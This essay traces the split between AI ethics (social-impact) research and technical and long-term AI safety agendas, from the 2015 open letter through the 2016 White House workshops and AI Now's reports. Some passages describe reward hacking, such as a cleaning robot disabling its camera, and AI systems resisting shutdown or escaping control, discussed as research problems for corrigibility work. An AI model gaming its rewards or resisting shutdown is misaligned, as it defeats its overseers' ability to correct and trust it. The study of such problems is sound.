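# Near-term social and economic impacts of AI compared with long-term and technical safety research agendas

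## Two research agendas and the words used to divide them

Since about 2015, a growing number of researchers have studied the harms and risks of artificial intelligence (AI), forming communities with different concerns and methods. *Social-impact research* is the study of the effects AI has now, or will have within a few years, on people, work, institutions and the distribution of power. A typical question is whether a facial-recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and the typical method is an audit, an outside test that compares the system's errors across groups. *Technical safety research* is the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended and withstand failure and misuse. Researchers might ask whether a robot that learns from rewards will find a way to collect them without doing its job, and test this by running the learning program in a simulated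 room. *Long-term research* deals with the risks of AI much more capable than current systems. These include existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Long-term researchers ask, for example, whether a machine more capable than its makers would stop them from switching it off, and they have relied heavily on theoretical argument and forecasting.

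"Technical" describes the methods of research and "long-term" describes the machines it concerns, but the terms are easy to confuse because many people do research that is both. An engineer who keeps a warehouse robot from running into people does technical safety research without considering the distant future. Drafting a treaty on machines that nobody has built yet is long-term research, though the lawyer who does it writes no code.

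The two communities are commonly called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but writers disagree about what separates them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes them by time, with ethics addressing immediate impacts and safety addressing existential threats. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) distinguishes them by how they frame alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend: safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focus mostly on anticipating what AI capabilities might bring. Research on controlling today's systems counts as safety if the fields are divided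 by framing, but has no clear place if they are divided by time.

### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 one document still covered most of these concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January for a conference on the future of AI. Galef announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) that leading researchers from industry and universities had signed an open letter on 11 January. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

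The letter is short and mild. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", which probably helped widen the range of people willing to sign. The signatories included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had just made the dangers of superhuman machines a public topic; the economist Erik Brynjolfsson; and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who a year later published an article denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the number of initial signatories at more than 70. The total later passed 11,000.

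A longer document with the same title accompanied the letter and set out possible research. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began their short-term list with economics, including which jobs AI will automate, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. They warned that automation might widen income inequality and that the burden might fall unevenly by race, class and gender. On law, they remarked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of thanks. After privacy and autonomous weapons, they covered computer science under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (ensuring that those requirements are the right ones), security (preventing outside manipulation),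 and control (enabling people to correct a system once it is running).

The long-term half uses the same four headings for machines that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under control, the short-term question is how an automated car should return control to its driver. The long-term concern is that a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't complete the task once it is off. For the same reason, it may try to gather resources it could use later. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or correction. They defended the expense by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even when a fire is unlikely.

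Technical work thus appears in both halves, while economics and law have their own sections only in the short-term half. Russell and colleagues covered both unemployment and the loss of control over superhuman machines, and few later agendas have been as broad. But a reader who relied on their headings would have classed inequality as a problem of the next few years.

According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk attended the conference, signed the letter and, days later on 15 January, announced a $10 million gift for research grants, which the institute would administer.

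### Safety problems in ordinary machine learning

One of the institute's 2015 grants supported Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, who wrote a paper on accidents with researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, a month before social-impact researchers discussed their own agenda at the AI Now symposium in New York. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) knew the literature on superintelligence but deliberately set it aside, writing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents." They drew their problems from existing machine learning and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

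"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. In the first two, the designer gives a robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). In the third, which the paper calls scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but cannot check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. For example, a robot that should throw out candy wrappers but keep stray phones cannot ask the staff about every object, so it has to generalise from a few answers. The last two problems arise from learning itself. A robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), and one trained on factory floors may bring harsh chemicals into an office (distributional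 shift).

None of these has an easy fix. A designer could discourage side effects by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's current state and its starting state. But a colleague who moves a chair also increases that distance, which gives the robot a reason to stop her. A better penalty would measure the distance from the state the room would have reached if the robot had stayed passive. Someone still has to define "passive", though, and suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when a robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box.

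Distributional shift matters most for the comparison with social-impact research. It occurs when the mix of cases in training, *p*₀, differs from the mix in actual use, *p*\*. The system should do well on *p*\*, or at least detect that it is doing badly and ask for help. One remedy assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed and that the right answer *y* for a given input *x* is the same in both settings, *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). The designer can then weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that inputs rare in training and common in use count for more. When the two mixes are very different, the weights become enormous and the estimates unreliable, because a few examples, such as a handful of photographs, have to represent a whole population.

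Dario Amodei applied the idea to a Google photo application that had labelled Black people as gorillas. In a conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he attributed the error partly to training data dominated by white faces, and said the program should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. A social-impact researcher would call the same error discrimination, and would ask who had tested the product and on whom. Both accounts can be true, but Amodei's leads to work on better estimates of uncertainty, while the other leads to audits and questions about the company.

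Raji and Dobbe (2024), writing from the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, took up that second line in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. In technical terms, the car lacked supervision. But American accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour and rarely did, and the official cause was the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe wanted a *sociotechnical* account of safety, which treats harm as the product of a system together with the people and institutions that use it. We cannot judge from a few chosen cases how often accidents have such causes, but it is hard to believe that better algorithms alone would have prevented this one.

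Amodei and colleagues were friendly to the research on either side of their own. They supported work on fairness, privacy and economic policy but left it to others. They observed, a little coolly, that the groups working on superintelligence did more philosophical work and had not focused much on modern machine learning. In the 2016 conversation Amodei suggested that today's faults, in a system more powerful than people, would produce the scenarios Bostrom described, and he hoped that work on them would help explain later ones. He also reported that Etzioni had said of the paper's authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

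### Presentists, futurists and other labels

Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute who interviewed Amodei that day, later offered a theory of the dispute in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). He called the two sides presentists, who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who think it should go to AI that could radically transform the world. He traced the futurist view to an old scientific ambition to build machines with general intelligence and to an ethical belief that future lives count as much as present ones. Because future people may vastly outnumber the living, this belief gives great weight to even a small chance of catastrophe. According to Baum, presentists prefer problems they can test, and some worry that talk of superintelligence will make the field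 less respectable. He found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in the courts also leads some futurists to overlook that bias.

He proposed dividing the field instead into *intellectualists*, who develop AI for its own sake, and *societalists*, who develop it for its effects on society, whether next year or next century. Societalists focused on the near term and those focused on the long term could then work together on professional norms that make researchers care about consequences, technical research useful in both the near and long term (his example was *Concrete Problems*), and public policy that builds lasting expertise in government.

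Baum based his portraits on reading and acquaintance rather than a survey, but his proposal has merit. His presentists include both critics of discriminatory software and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. They share little besides a time horizon, and the new division would separate them. Baum conceded that societalists would still argue about which harms come first. He also recommended promoting near-term issues, partly because some of the people drawn in might later come to share long-term concerns. He called this a win for both sides, though a social-impact researcher could fairly see it as recruitment.

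Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, kept the division between the two groups but gave each a reason to read the other's work. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now could affect long-run outcomes, so long-term researchers should care about them, and that researchers on present problems could use their long-term colleagues' forecasts and contingency plans. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the argument came at least partly from the long-term side.

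In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) asked for even less agreement. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without reconciling their reasons for it. They warned of what happened in nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 turned into caricature. As a hopeful example, they cited a group of scientists whose united opposition to anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the 1972 treaty. A few historical parallels are weak proof, but they suggest that a divided field could lose influence with policymakers.

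### Four scales in place of one

Stix and Maas also drew on a 2020 proposal by Prunkl and Whittlestone, who argued that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate things: the *capabilities* of the AI in question, the timing of its *impacts*, the *certainty* of those impacts, and their *extremity*. Each is a matter of degree. Three familiar worries can be rated roughly as follows, though people will dispute some of the ratings.

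| | Facial-recognition errors | Job loss | An AI system escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Systems already in use | Anything from today's software to machines that can do most work | Systems more capable than people for the catastrophic version; today's for lesser failures |
| **Impacts** | Immediate, and lasting if institutions build on a faulty system | Soon, and perhaps for generations if wealth settles in few hands | Soon or far off; permanent at the worst |
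| **Certainty** | High: outsiders can measure the errors | High that some jobs change, low on the total | Disputed for the catastrophic version |
| **Extremity** | Grave for the person misidentified, limited in each case | From a lost wage to lasting inequality across a society | Up to human extinction |

The label "near-term" suits facial-recognition errors fairly well, but it is most misleading for job loss. Job loss usually counts as a near-term problem, as it did in the priorities document, but its effects may be long-lasting. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. Quite ordinary machines could start such a change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of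 AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) defines "long-term" by how long the effects last, with a hundred years as a rough mark, and on that definition its list includes power and inequality as well as scientific progress and conflict.

Small failures already provide evidence about escape from control, so the label is misleading in the opposite way here, because it suggests that the evidence will come only from future machines. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, which Raji and Dobbe also examined, the driver could have overridden the car at any moment, but he had come to rely on it and did not react.

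Separating the four scales shows a disagreement that timing doesn't settle, because some people would rather work on a harm that is certain and moderate, and others on one that is doubtful and enormous. The scales also leave out who suffers a harm and who had the power to prevent it, which Raji and Dobbe consider a large part of safety.

A fair comparison of the agendas therefore has to ask further questions about every episode from the 2016 symposium onwards, including who set the agenda, who paid for the work, which harms counted and to whom, what the researchers accepted as evidence, and what each side said about the other. On evidence, Stix and Maas point out that one observer may see the failures of present systems as a small-scale preview of trouble with later ones, while another finds that extrapolation unwarranted. Amodei and colleagues wished the fairness researchers well and continued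 with their own work. Other writers have turned to the distraction argument, the claim that speculative future risks draw attention and money away from harms happening now.

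## The 2016 White House workshops and the AI Now symposium

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the distraction argument in print in June 2016, during a series of public workshops she was helping to organise with the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, had announced the workshops on 3 May. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took the news as a sign that the topic had become mainstream. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, wrote in the announcement that the discussions would contribute to a public report later in the year. Robohub reprinted his announcement as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*.

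The White House announced four workshops, but *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the resulting report by the National Science and Technology Council, lists five. The first, in Seattle on 24 May, covered law and governance, and the second, in Washington on 7 June, covered beneficial uses of AI. The third was a session at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto. Technical safety and social impact then had separate workshops, one on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June and one on social and economic impacts in New York on 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person.

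### Safety in Pittsburgh, society in New York

Carnegie Mellon University, the host in Pittsburgh, treated safety as an engineering problem. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, said that 17 technical experts from universities, companies and government would take part. The organiser, the computer scientist William Scherlis, spoke of a "window of opportunity" to make safety part of ordinary engineering practice while AI was still young. The university's example was a self-driving car that needs to get a human driver's attention and hand over control in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains, learning makes this harder. The car's behaviour changes as it learns, so earlier test results may no longer hold. It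 also meets other makers' learning systems, and nobody can test every combination.

A smaller, preparatory technical workshop was held in Pittsburgh the day before. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, whose paper on accidents had come out that month, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015. Long-term researchers were therefore included. But the public sessions had titles such as "Mathematical Models and Reasoning" and "Systems and Safety Engineering", and none had superintelligence, jobs or discrimination in its title.

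The subtitle of the New York event, "AI Now", limited it to social and economic implications "in the Near-Term". The White House science office and the National Economic Council ran it with New York University's Information Law Institute. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired it, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts received primers in advance, spent the day in a closed workshop and then joined a free public event in the evening. The four themes were inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. CIPR, an information-policy centre in Milwaukee whose director took part, gives the time horizon as the next five to ten years.

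Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present" and asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks. An engineer in Pittsburgh might ask whether a self-driving car will hit somebody, while Crawford's questions also raise issues such as whose streets the company uses for its tests and whether the residents had any say. The panellists in New York discussed consent to the use of personal data, police body camera footage and income disparity.

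Both events relied on people whose employers sold AI. Amodei and Whittaker worked at Google, and Crawford worked at Microsoft. Their jobs gave them knowledge that outsiders lacked, but left both agendas open to the suspicion that the companies were choosing their own critics. Crawford and Whittaker did, however, criticize the dominance of large companies in their later report.

### What the symposium report recommended

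*The AI Now Report* came out in September 2016. It has six authors, according to Crawford's list of publications, and they "tabled" the 25-page document with the White House science office.

On inequality, *The AI Now Report* distinguished two ways that data can bias an AI system. The data may be wrong or incomplete, or they may accurately record unfair treatment, as when a program learns whom to promote from an industry that has long preferred men. More careful data collection helps only with the first problem. The report also raised concerns about who can build AI. Training a model takes large amounts of data and computing power, so "it's not possible to DIY AI without significant resources," and a handful of large actors dominate the research, according to a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2016). The report recommended wider access to data, computing and training, especially for groups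 that lack them, and more diversity among developers.

The AI Now Report considered how AI might change working conditions as well as how many jobs it might take. Employers were already using software to manage people, and the report called for new definitions of fair labour practice to match. It also called for research into other ways of distributing income, in case machines took over more repetitive work. In healthcare, the concern was again partly about data, since a diagnostic tool will serve patients badly if it relies on records that leave out people like them. The report proposed updating the ethical codes of doctors and hospital workers as well as those of computer scientists.

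On ethics, The AI Now Report recommended telling people when an automated system is judging them, giving them a way to contest the result, and studying what it would mean to opt out. It also asked the government to make clear that neither the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids research into fairness, a recommendation that is probably more useful to researchers than it sounds. A researcher who sets up false accounts to find out whether a website discriminates may be breaking its terms of use, and in 2016 that carried some risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Without the government's assurance, outside audits depend on the goodwill of the companies being audited.

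Measurement came up under every theme. Crawford and Whittaker had argued in an essay that month, which Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement* (2016) quotes at length, that AI need not be worse than the human procedures it replaces and might well be less biased. They objected that institutions were adopting it before anyone had rigorously studied its accuracy or effects. The report therefore called for ways to test systems before release and in use. Amodei and colleagues had wanted much the same thing, but with the program itself detecting when it performs badly. Most of the report's recommendations are for research, access or better training, and none is for a ban or a licence, which made them easy for a government to welcome.

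### Furman on whether this time is different

Jason Furman, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, made the most detailed argument at the symposium. He thought the country had too little AI, and he addressed the old dispute over whether machines will leave people without work. In *Is This Time Different?*, Furman (2016) saw little reason to expect AI to affect the economy very differently from earlier technologies. His worry was "not that this time could be different" but that it would be the same as the past few decades.

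Furman began by noting that productivity had grown more slowly in the decade to 2014 than in the decade before in 30 of 31 advanced economies. In the United States, the annual rate had dropped from 2.3 to 1.1 percent. A study of 17 countries credited industrial robots with 0.4 percentage points of annual growth between 1993 and 2007, a little over a tenth of the total. AI had not yet had a large effect. Furman wanted more AI and more public research to produce it, since private investors had put $2.4 billion into AI in 2015 and the National Science Foundation only about $200 million.

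Furman then said that over long periods about 95 percent of Americans who wanted a job could find one, despite enormous changes in technology, because wages adjust until the demand for workers matches the supply. This adjustment has been painful for less skilled workers. In 1975, full-time workers with only a high school degree earned more than 80 percent as much as those with a college degree. By 2014, they earned less than 60 percent as much. Furman warned that people may keep their jobs only because they accept lower pay.

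To see whom AI might affect, Furman's staff took estimates by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who had put about half of American jobs at risk of automation, and sorted the occupations by pay. The results were 83 percent for work paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent for $20 to $40, and 4 percent above $40. Furman described these as the shares of jobs that would come under pressure, but his chart labelled them as the median probability of automation in each band. A median of 83 percent means that half the occupations in the band have at least that probability of automation, not that 83 percent of the jobs will disappear. Other researchers disputed the underlying estimates. A study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had put only 9 percent of jobs at risk, largely because it looked at the separate tasks within a job, some of which are hard to automate. Furman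 called Frey and Osborne's figures a plausible but highly uncertain guess and relied on the contrast between the bands, which is so large that it might hold even if the estimates were far off.

Furman was less sure about full employment than his opening suggested. Among American men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work had fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 88 percent, or nearly 0.2 percentage points a year, and the fall was largest among the less educated. Automation and globalisation were likely causes. In economic theory, displaced workers find new jobs in the long run, but Furman pointed out that the "short run" could last for decades. Other rich countries had adopted similar machines, and most had seen smaller increases in inequality and smaller falls in men's participation, so he thought the effects of technology depended in large part on institutions such as wage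 bargaining, education and help with finding work.

This led Furman to oppose replacing the safety net with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Existing programmes go mainly to the poorer half of the population, so spreading the same budget over everyone would roughly halve what the poor receive unless taxes rose steeply. He also disliked that the policy gave up on keeping people in work. The symposium report was more open to alternative forms of income, so even those who studied near-term effects did not share a single economic programme.

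Furman based his forecast on past technologies partly because he judged that people still had a large advantage over machines in social intelligence, creativity and general intelligence. Those precedents will be a poor guide if that advantage disappears, a possibility that long-term researchers study. In 2016 he had to rely almost entirely on evidence about robots, wages and history, but economists have since gathered a great deal of evidence on AI and jobs.

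### The case for the near term

Before the symposium, Crawford wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom about superhuman machines had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that programmers were already building into software.

Her first example in the New York Times article was the Google photo error that Amodei also discussed. She too blamed the training data, and she added the example of Nikon cameras that read Asian faces as blinking. Her most serious case came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had investigated software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants,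 and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk twice as often. The company behind the software kept its formulas secret, so nobody outside it could explain the difference, and better estimates of uncertainty would not have told the defendants why they got their scores.

In her closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might be the biggest threat left. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here." This may explain why some people find one danger more vivid than another, but a warning can be right whoever gives it. Crawford also did not show that the money for safety research would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination. Musk's $10 million for safety grants was small beside the $2.4 billion that Furman counted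 in private AI investment, most of which went to neither cause.

Crawford made a fuller case in October with Ryan Calo, a law professor whose laboratory had co-hosted the Seattle workshop. Crawford and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI had both spoken there, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in the *Nature* comment *There is a blind spot in AI research* that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, although researchers had no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people.

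Crawford and Calo found the usual responses useful but insufficient. Companies often "deploy and comply": they release a product, follow the rules and fix what the public complains about, as Google did with its photo labels. Designers may consult future users and build those users' values into a product, but this tends to assume that the product should be built. Philosophers offer thought experiments about superintelligence, or about a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought these thought experiments left out more ordinary questions, such as whether the money for driverless cars would do more good in public transport.

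Safety research fits awkwardly into this scheme. Crawford and Calo put Google's proposed "red button" for halting a system under compliance, although no regulator had asked for the work behind it. That work was a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on how to stop learning machines from resisting interruption.

Instead of these responses, Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which considers a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation. The Chicago police had used software to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that people on the list became more likely to attract police attention, but crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data, consult the neighbourhoods, and ask whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely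 to commit misconduct.

Another of their examples was a program, described by researchers in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who went on to need further care. The program rated them as low risk because its data reflected the benefit of intensive care.

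This failure is relevant to both agendas. In the notation of distributional shift, let *x* be a patient with asthma and *y* a complication. In the training records, *p*₀(*y*|*x*) was low because these patients got intensive care. Had doctors followed the program and sent them home, *p*\*(*y*|*x*) would have been much higher. Giving more weight to rare inputs fails here because it assumes that the two probabilities are equal. An engineer can state the error exactly but has to know the hospital's admission rule to find its cause. Crawford and Calo wanted someone to look for such rules, and for the insurance policies that also shape patients' records.

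Their proposal is hard to put into practice because nobody can think through "all the possible effects" of a system on all parties, and they gave no rule for when to stop or how to weigh one effect against another. They were asking funders to support a field that did not yet have its methods. Long-term safety research was in roughly the same position.

### The two White House reports

The government published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October, the same week as the *Nature* comment. Barack Obama had already indicated his priorities in an interview with *Wired*. He said that most people were worrying about "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" rather than about the singularity, the point at which machines race ahead of human intelligence (World Economic Forum, 2016).

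The National Science and Technology Council drew on all the workshops and on 161 written responses from the public, most of which advised against broad regulation of AI. It took up the main concerns of the New York symposium, warning that automation would hit lower-wage jobs hardest and might widen inequality, and that automated decisions about people raised questions of justice and accountability. The council traced the concern with fairness to White House reports on big data from 2014, so the symposium was not its only source. It also took up the subject of the Pittsburgh workshop, describing the difficulty of moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the open world outside, and advised AI engineers to learn from the builders of aircraft and bridges.

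The council also tried to connect fairness and safety. "At a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related", it wrote, since in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely. This reasoning is sensible for problems such as a court's risk score that is wrong more often for one group, but it doesn't cover whether the court should use a score in the first place.

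The council said that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. First, it said machines as capable as people across the full range of mental tasks were at least decades away, a view it attributed to a consensus of private-sector experts. Second, it said the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with current security, privacy and safety risks, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The second reason is more interesting because people on both sides could accept it without giving up their beliefs, but it depends on the first. If very capable machines are decades away, research and practice on smaller problems may be enough preparation. If they are close, a government might need measures that no present harm would justify, such as limits on how capable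 a system a company may build. The council called broadly human-level machines within 20 years "very unlikely", which looks overconfident given the progress since then.

Some long-term researchers were pleased at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep superhuman AI under control, had submitted its own comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the report "very promising" and highlights the recommendation to fund research on longer-term capabilities. Official recognition and the prospect of money probably mattered more to a small field than the sentence about current policy.

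Bill Hibbard, who had written a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that natural human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, whereas artificial brains will differ in intelligence as much as buildings and ships differ in size. He predicted that the rich will buy larger brains and become richer still, until ordinary people can't follow the language in which the most intelligent minds discuss policy. The argument is speculative, but its subject is inequality, the first theme of the New York symposium. The council had placed inequality among the economic effects of automation and superintelligence among distant fears. Hibbard's objection fits neither category because it concerns inequality caused by superintelligence.

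On 20 December the White House published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which dealt only with the economy. Staff of Furman's council contributed to it, and the Executive Office of the President credited what it had learned from the year's workshops and consultations. The summary quoted in beSpacific's *Report* makes Furman's argument that whether AI brings unemployment and inequality depends on institutions and policies as well as on the technology. Frey and Osborne's research appears again, as their employer, the Oxford Martin School (2016), announced. Inside Privacy's *White House Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (2016) highlights the finding that the threatened jobs are concentrated among lower-paid workers. The White House proposed to invest in AI, to educate people for the jobs it would create, and to support workers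 who lost theirs. Obama left office a month later, leaving Donald Trump's administration to decide whether to carry out these proposals.

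## AI Now's annual reports and symposia after 2016

The Obama administration left office six months after the New York symposium, but Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker made the event annual and built an institute around it. On 18 October 2017 the AI Now Institute (2017) published a second report and announced that it would launch at New York University the next month. It chose four subjects: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. Safety was part of this social-impact agenda from the beginning, though the institute's early examples were cars and hospital software already in use.

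The MacArthur Foundation supported the 2017 report. The announcement mentions no corporate donor and no rule about accepting one. Whittaker still worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft, but this doesn't seem to have softened their criticism. In 2018 they and their colleagues criticised Google's work for a Pentagon drone programme and a Minnesota university's use of Microsoft software to guess students' emotions from a webcam.

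Donors were also giving more to this kind of research than Crawford's 2016 complaint might suggest. According to the Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022), a separate initiative on AI ethics had raised $26 million by 2017 from the investor Reid Hoffman and several foundations. That was more than twice Elon Musk's gift for safety research, although comparing two funds is a poor way to judge how much money each field received overall.

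### 2017: black boxes in public agencies

*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) kept the themes of labour and ethics from the year before and added bias and civil liberties. Its first recommendation was that agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine, whether supplied by a vendor or written by agency staff. At a minimum, the public should be able to audit and test them. A complicated program could presumably stay in use if it passed. In remarks that the institute reprinted in *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, Crawford said that an agency can disclose how well a system performs without publishing its code.

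One case behind this demand came from Houston, where the school district used a company's software to decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce the scores, and teachers who objected were told they simply had to believe the system. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can’t Explain AI’s Decisions It Shouldn’t Use It* (2017) reported that the teachers had won in court and that the software had violated their constitutional right to due process. A year later, the institute gave a more cautious account, in which the judge ruled that such use *could* violate due process and the district then settled and agreed to abandon the software. A settlement gives the next lawsuit weaker support than a final judgment would have.

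Campolo and colleagues reported mixed evidence on the use of algorithms in courts. One study, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, had found that judges could use a learning algorithm to jail fewer people before trial. But it is hard to tell how accurate a risk score is once judges act on it. Only released defendants can commit another crime, so a court that detains everyone with a high score never learns which of them would not have reoffended.

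Some questions about such scores remain even when they are open to inspection. The criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues had argued that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can't be equally fair to both by every measure. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A score catches 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend, so it looks even-handed. But in the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10 percent of the 80 who would not reoffend. ProPublica had found a gap of this kind between Black and white defendants. An audit can reveal the gap, but somebody still has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and Campolo and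 colleagues pointed out that this is partly a judgement about how society should work.

On labour, the report focused more on how software was affecting people at work than on how many jobs machines would take. Uber gave its drivers about 15 seconds to accept a ride and did not show them the destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. When the company wanted more cars on the road, it messaged drivers that they were close to an earnings target. Veriato sold software that recorded office workers' browsing, email and chat, took periodic screenshots, and flagged unusual behaviour. Crawford and two legal scholars had looked for US laws limiting such monitoring and found very few. The report called for more research and policymaking on the subject, and suggested that unions help to design the platforms their members work on.

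In the announcement, Whittaker presented all this as a correction to "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in discussions of AI risk, echoing Crawford's argument that this focus was a distraction. The report was milder about long-term researchers. It named the Future of Life Institute among several bodies, including two engineering and computing societies, that had written ethical principles for AI. Campolo and colleagues called these principles a positive step but objected that they all relied on companies to adopt them voluntarily.

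AI Now sometimes considered the long term too. It called bias "long term and structural" and warned that the imbalance of power between institutions that collect data and the people who supply it might soon become very hard to reverse. Researchers at Cambridge later classed that sort of lock-in as a long-term impact of AI.

No government stopped using black boxes because of the report, but in 2018 New York City set up a task force on automated decisions, which Crawford and Whittaker called the first of its kind in the country. The institute meanwhile designed its own procedure, the algorithmic impact assessment. Inverse's *AI research institute outlines responsible algorithm recommendations* explains that agencies would first publish when and how they use algorithms. Residents could then question a system, and perhaps reject it, before the agency put it into service.

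### 2018: regulators, secrecy and dissent

By 2018 the symposium was mainly a public event, and more than 1,000 people registered for it. The AI Now Institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability* describes three panels on facial recognition, inequality and austerity, and cooperation between researchers and labour organisers, held at a New York University theatre on 16 October. The speakers included Timnit Gebru, who had co-written a study of facial-recognition errors, and Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator on extreme poverty. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer from Arkansas, talked about suing over an algorithm. The institute described "a shift in urgency and tactics" as academics, advocates and technology workers began to organise.

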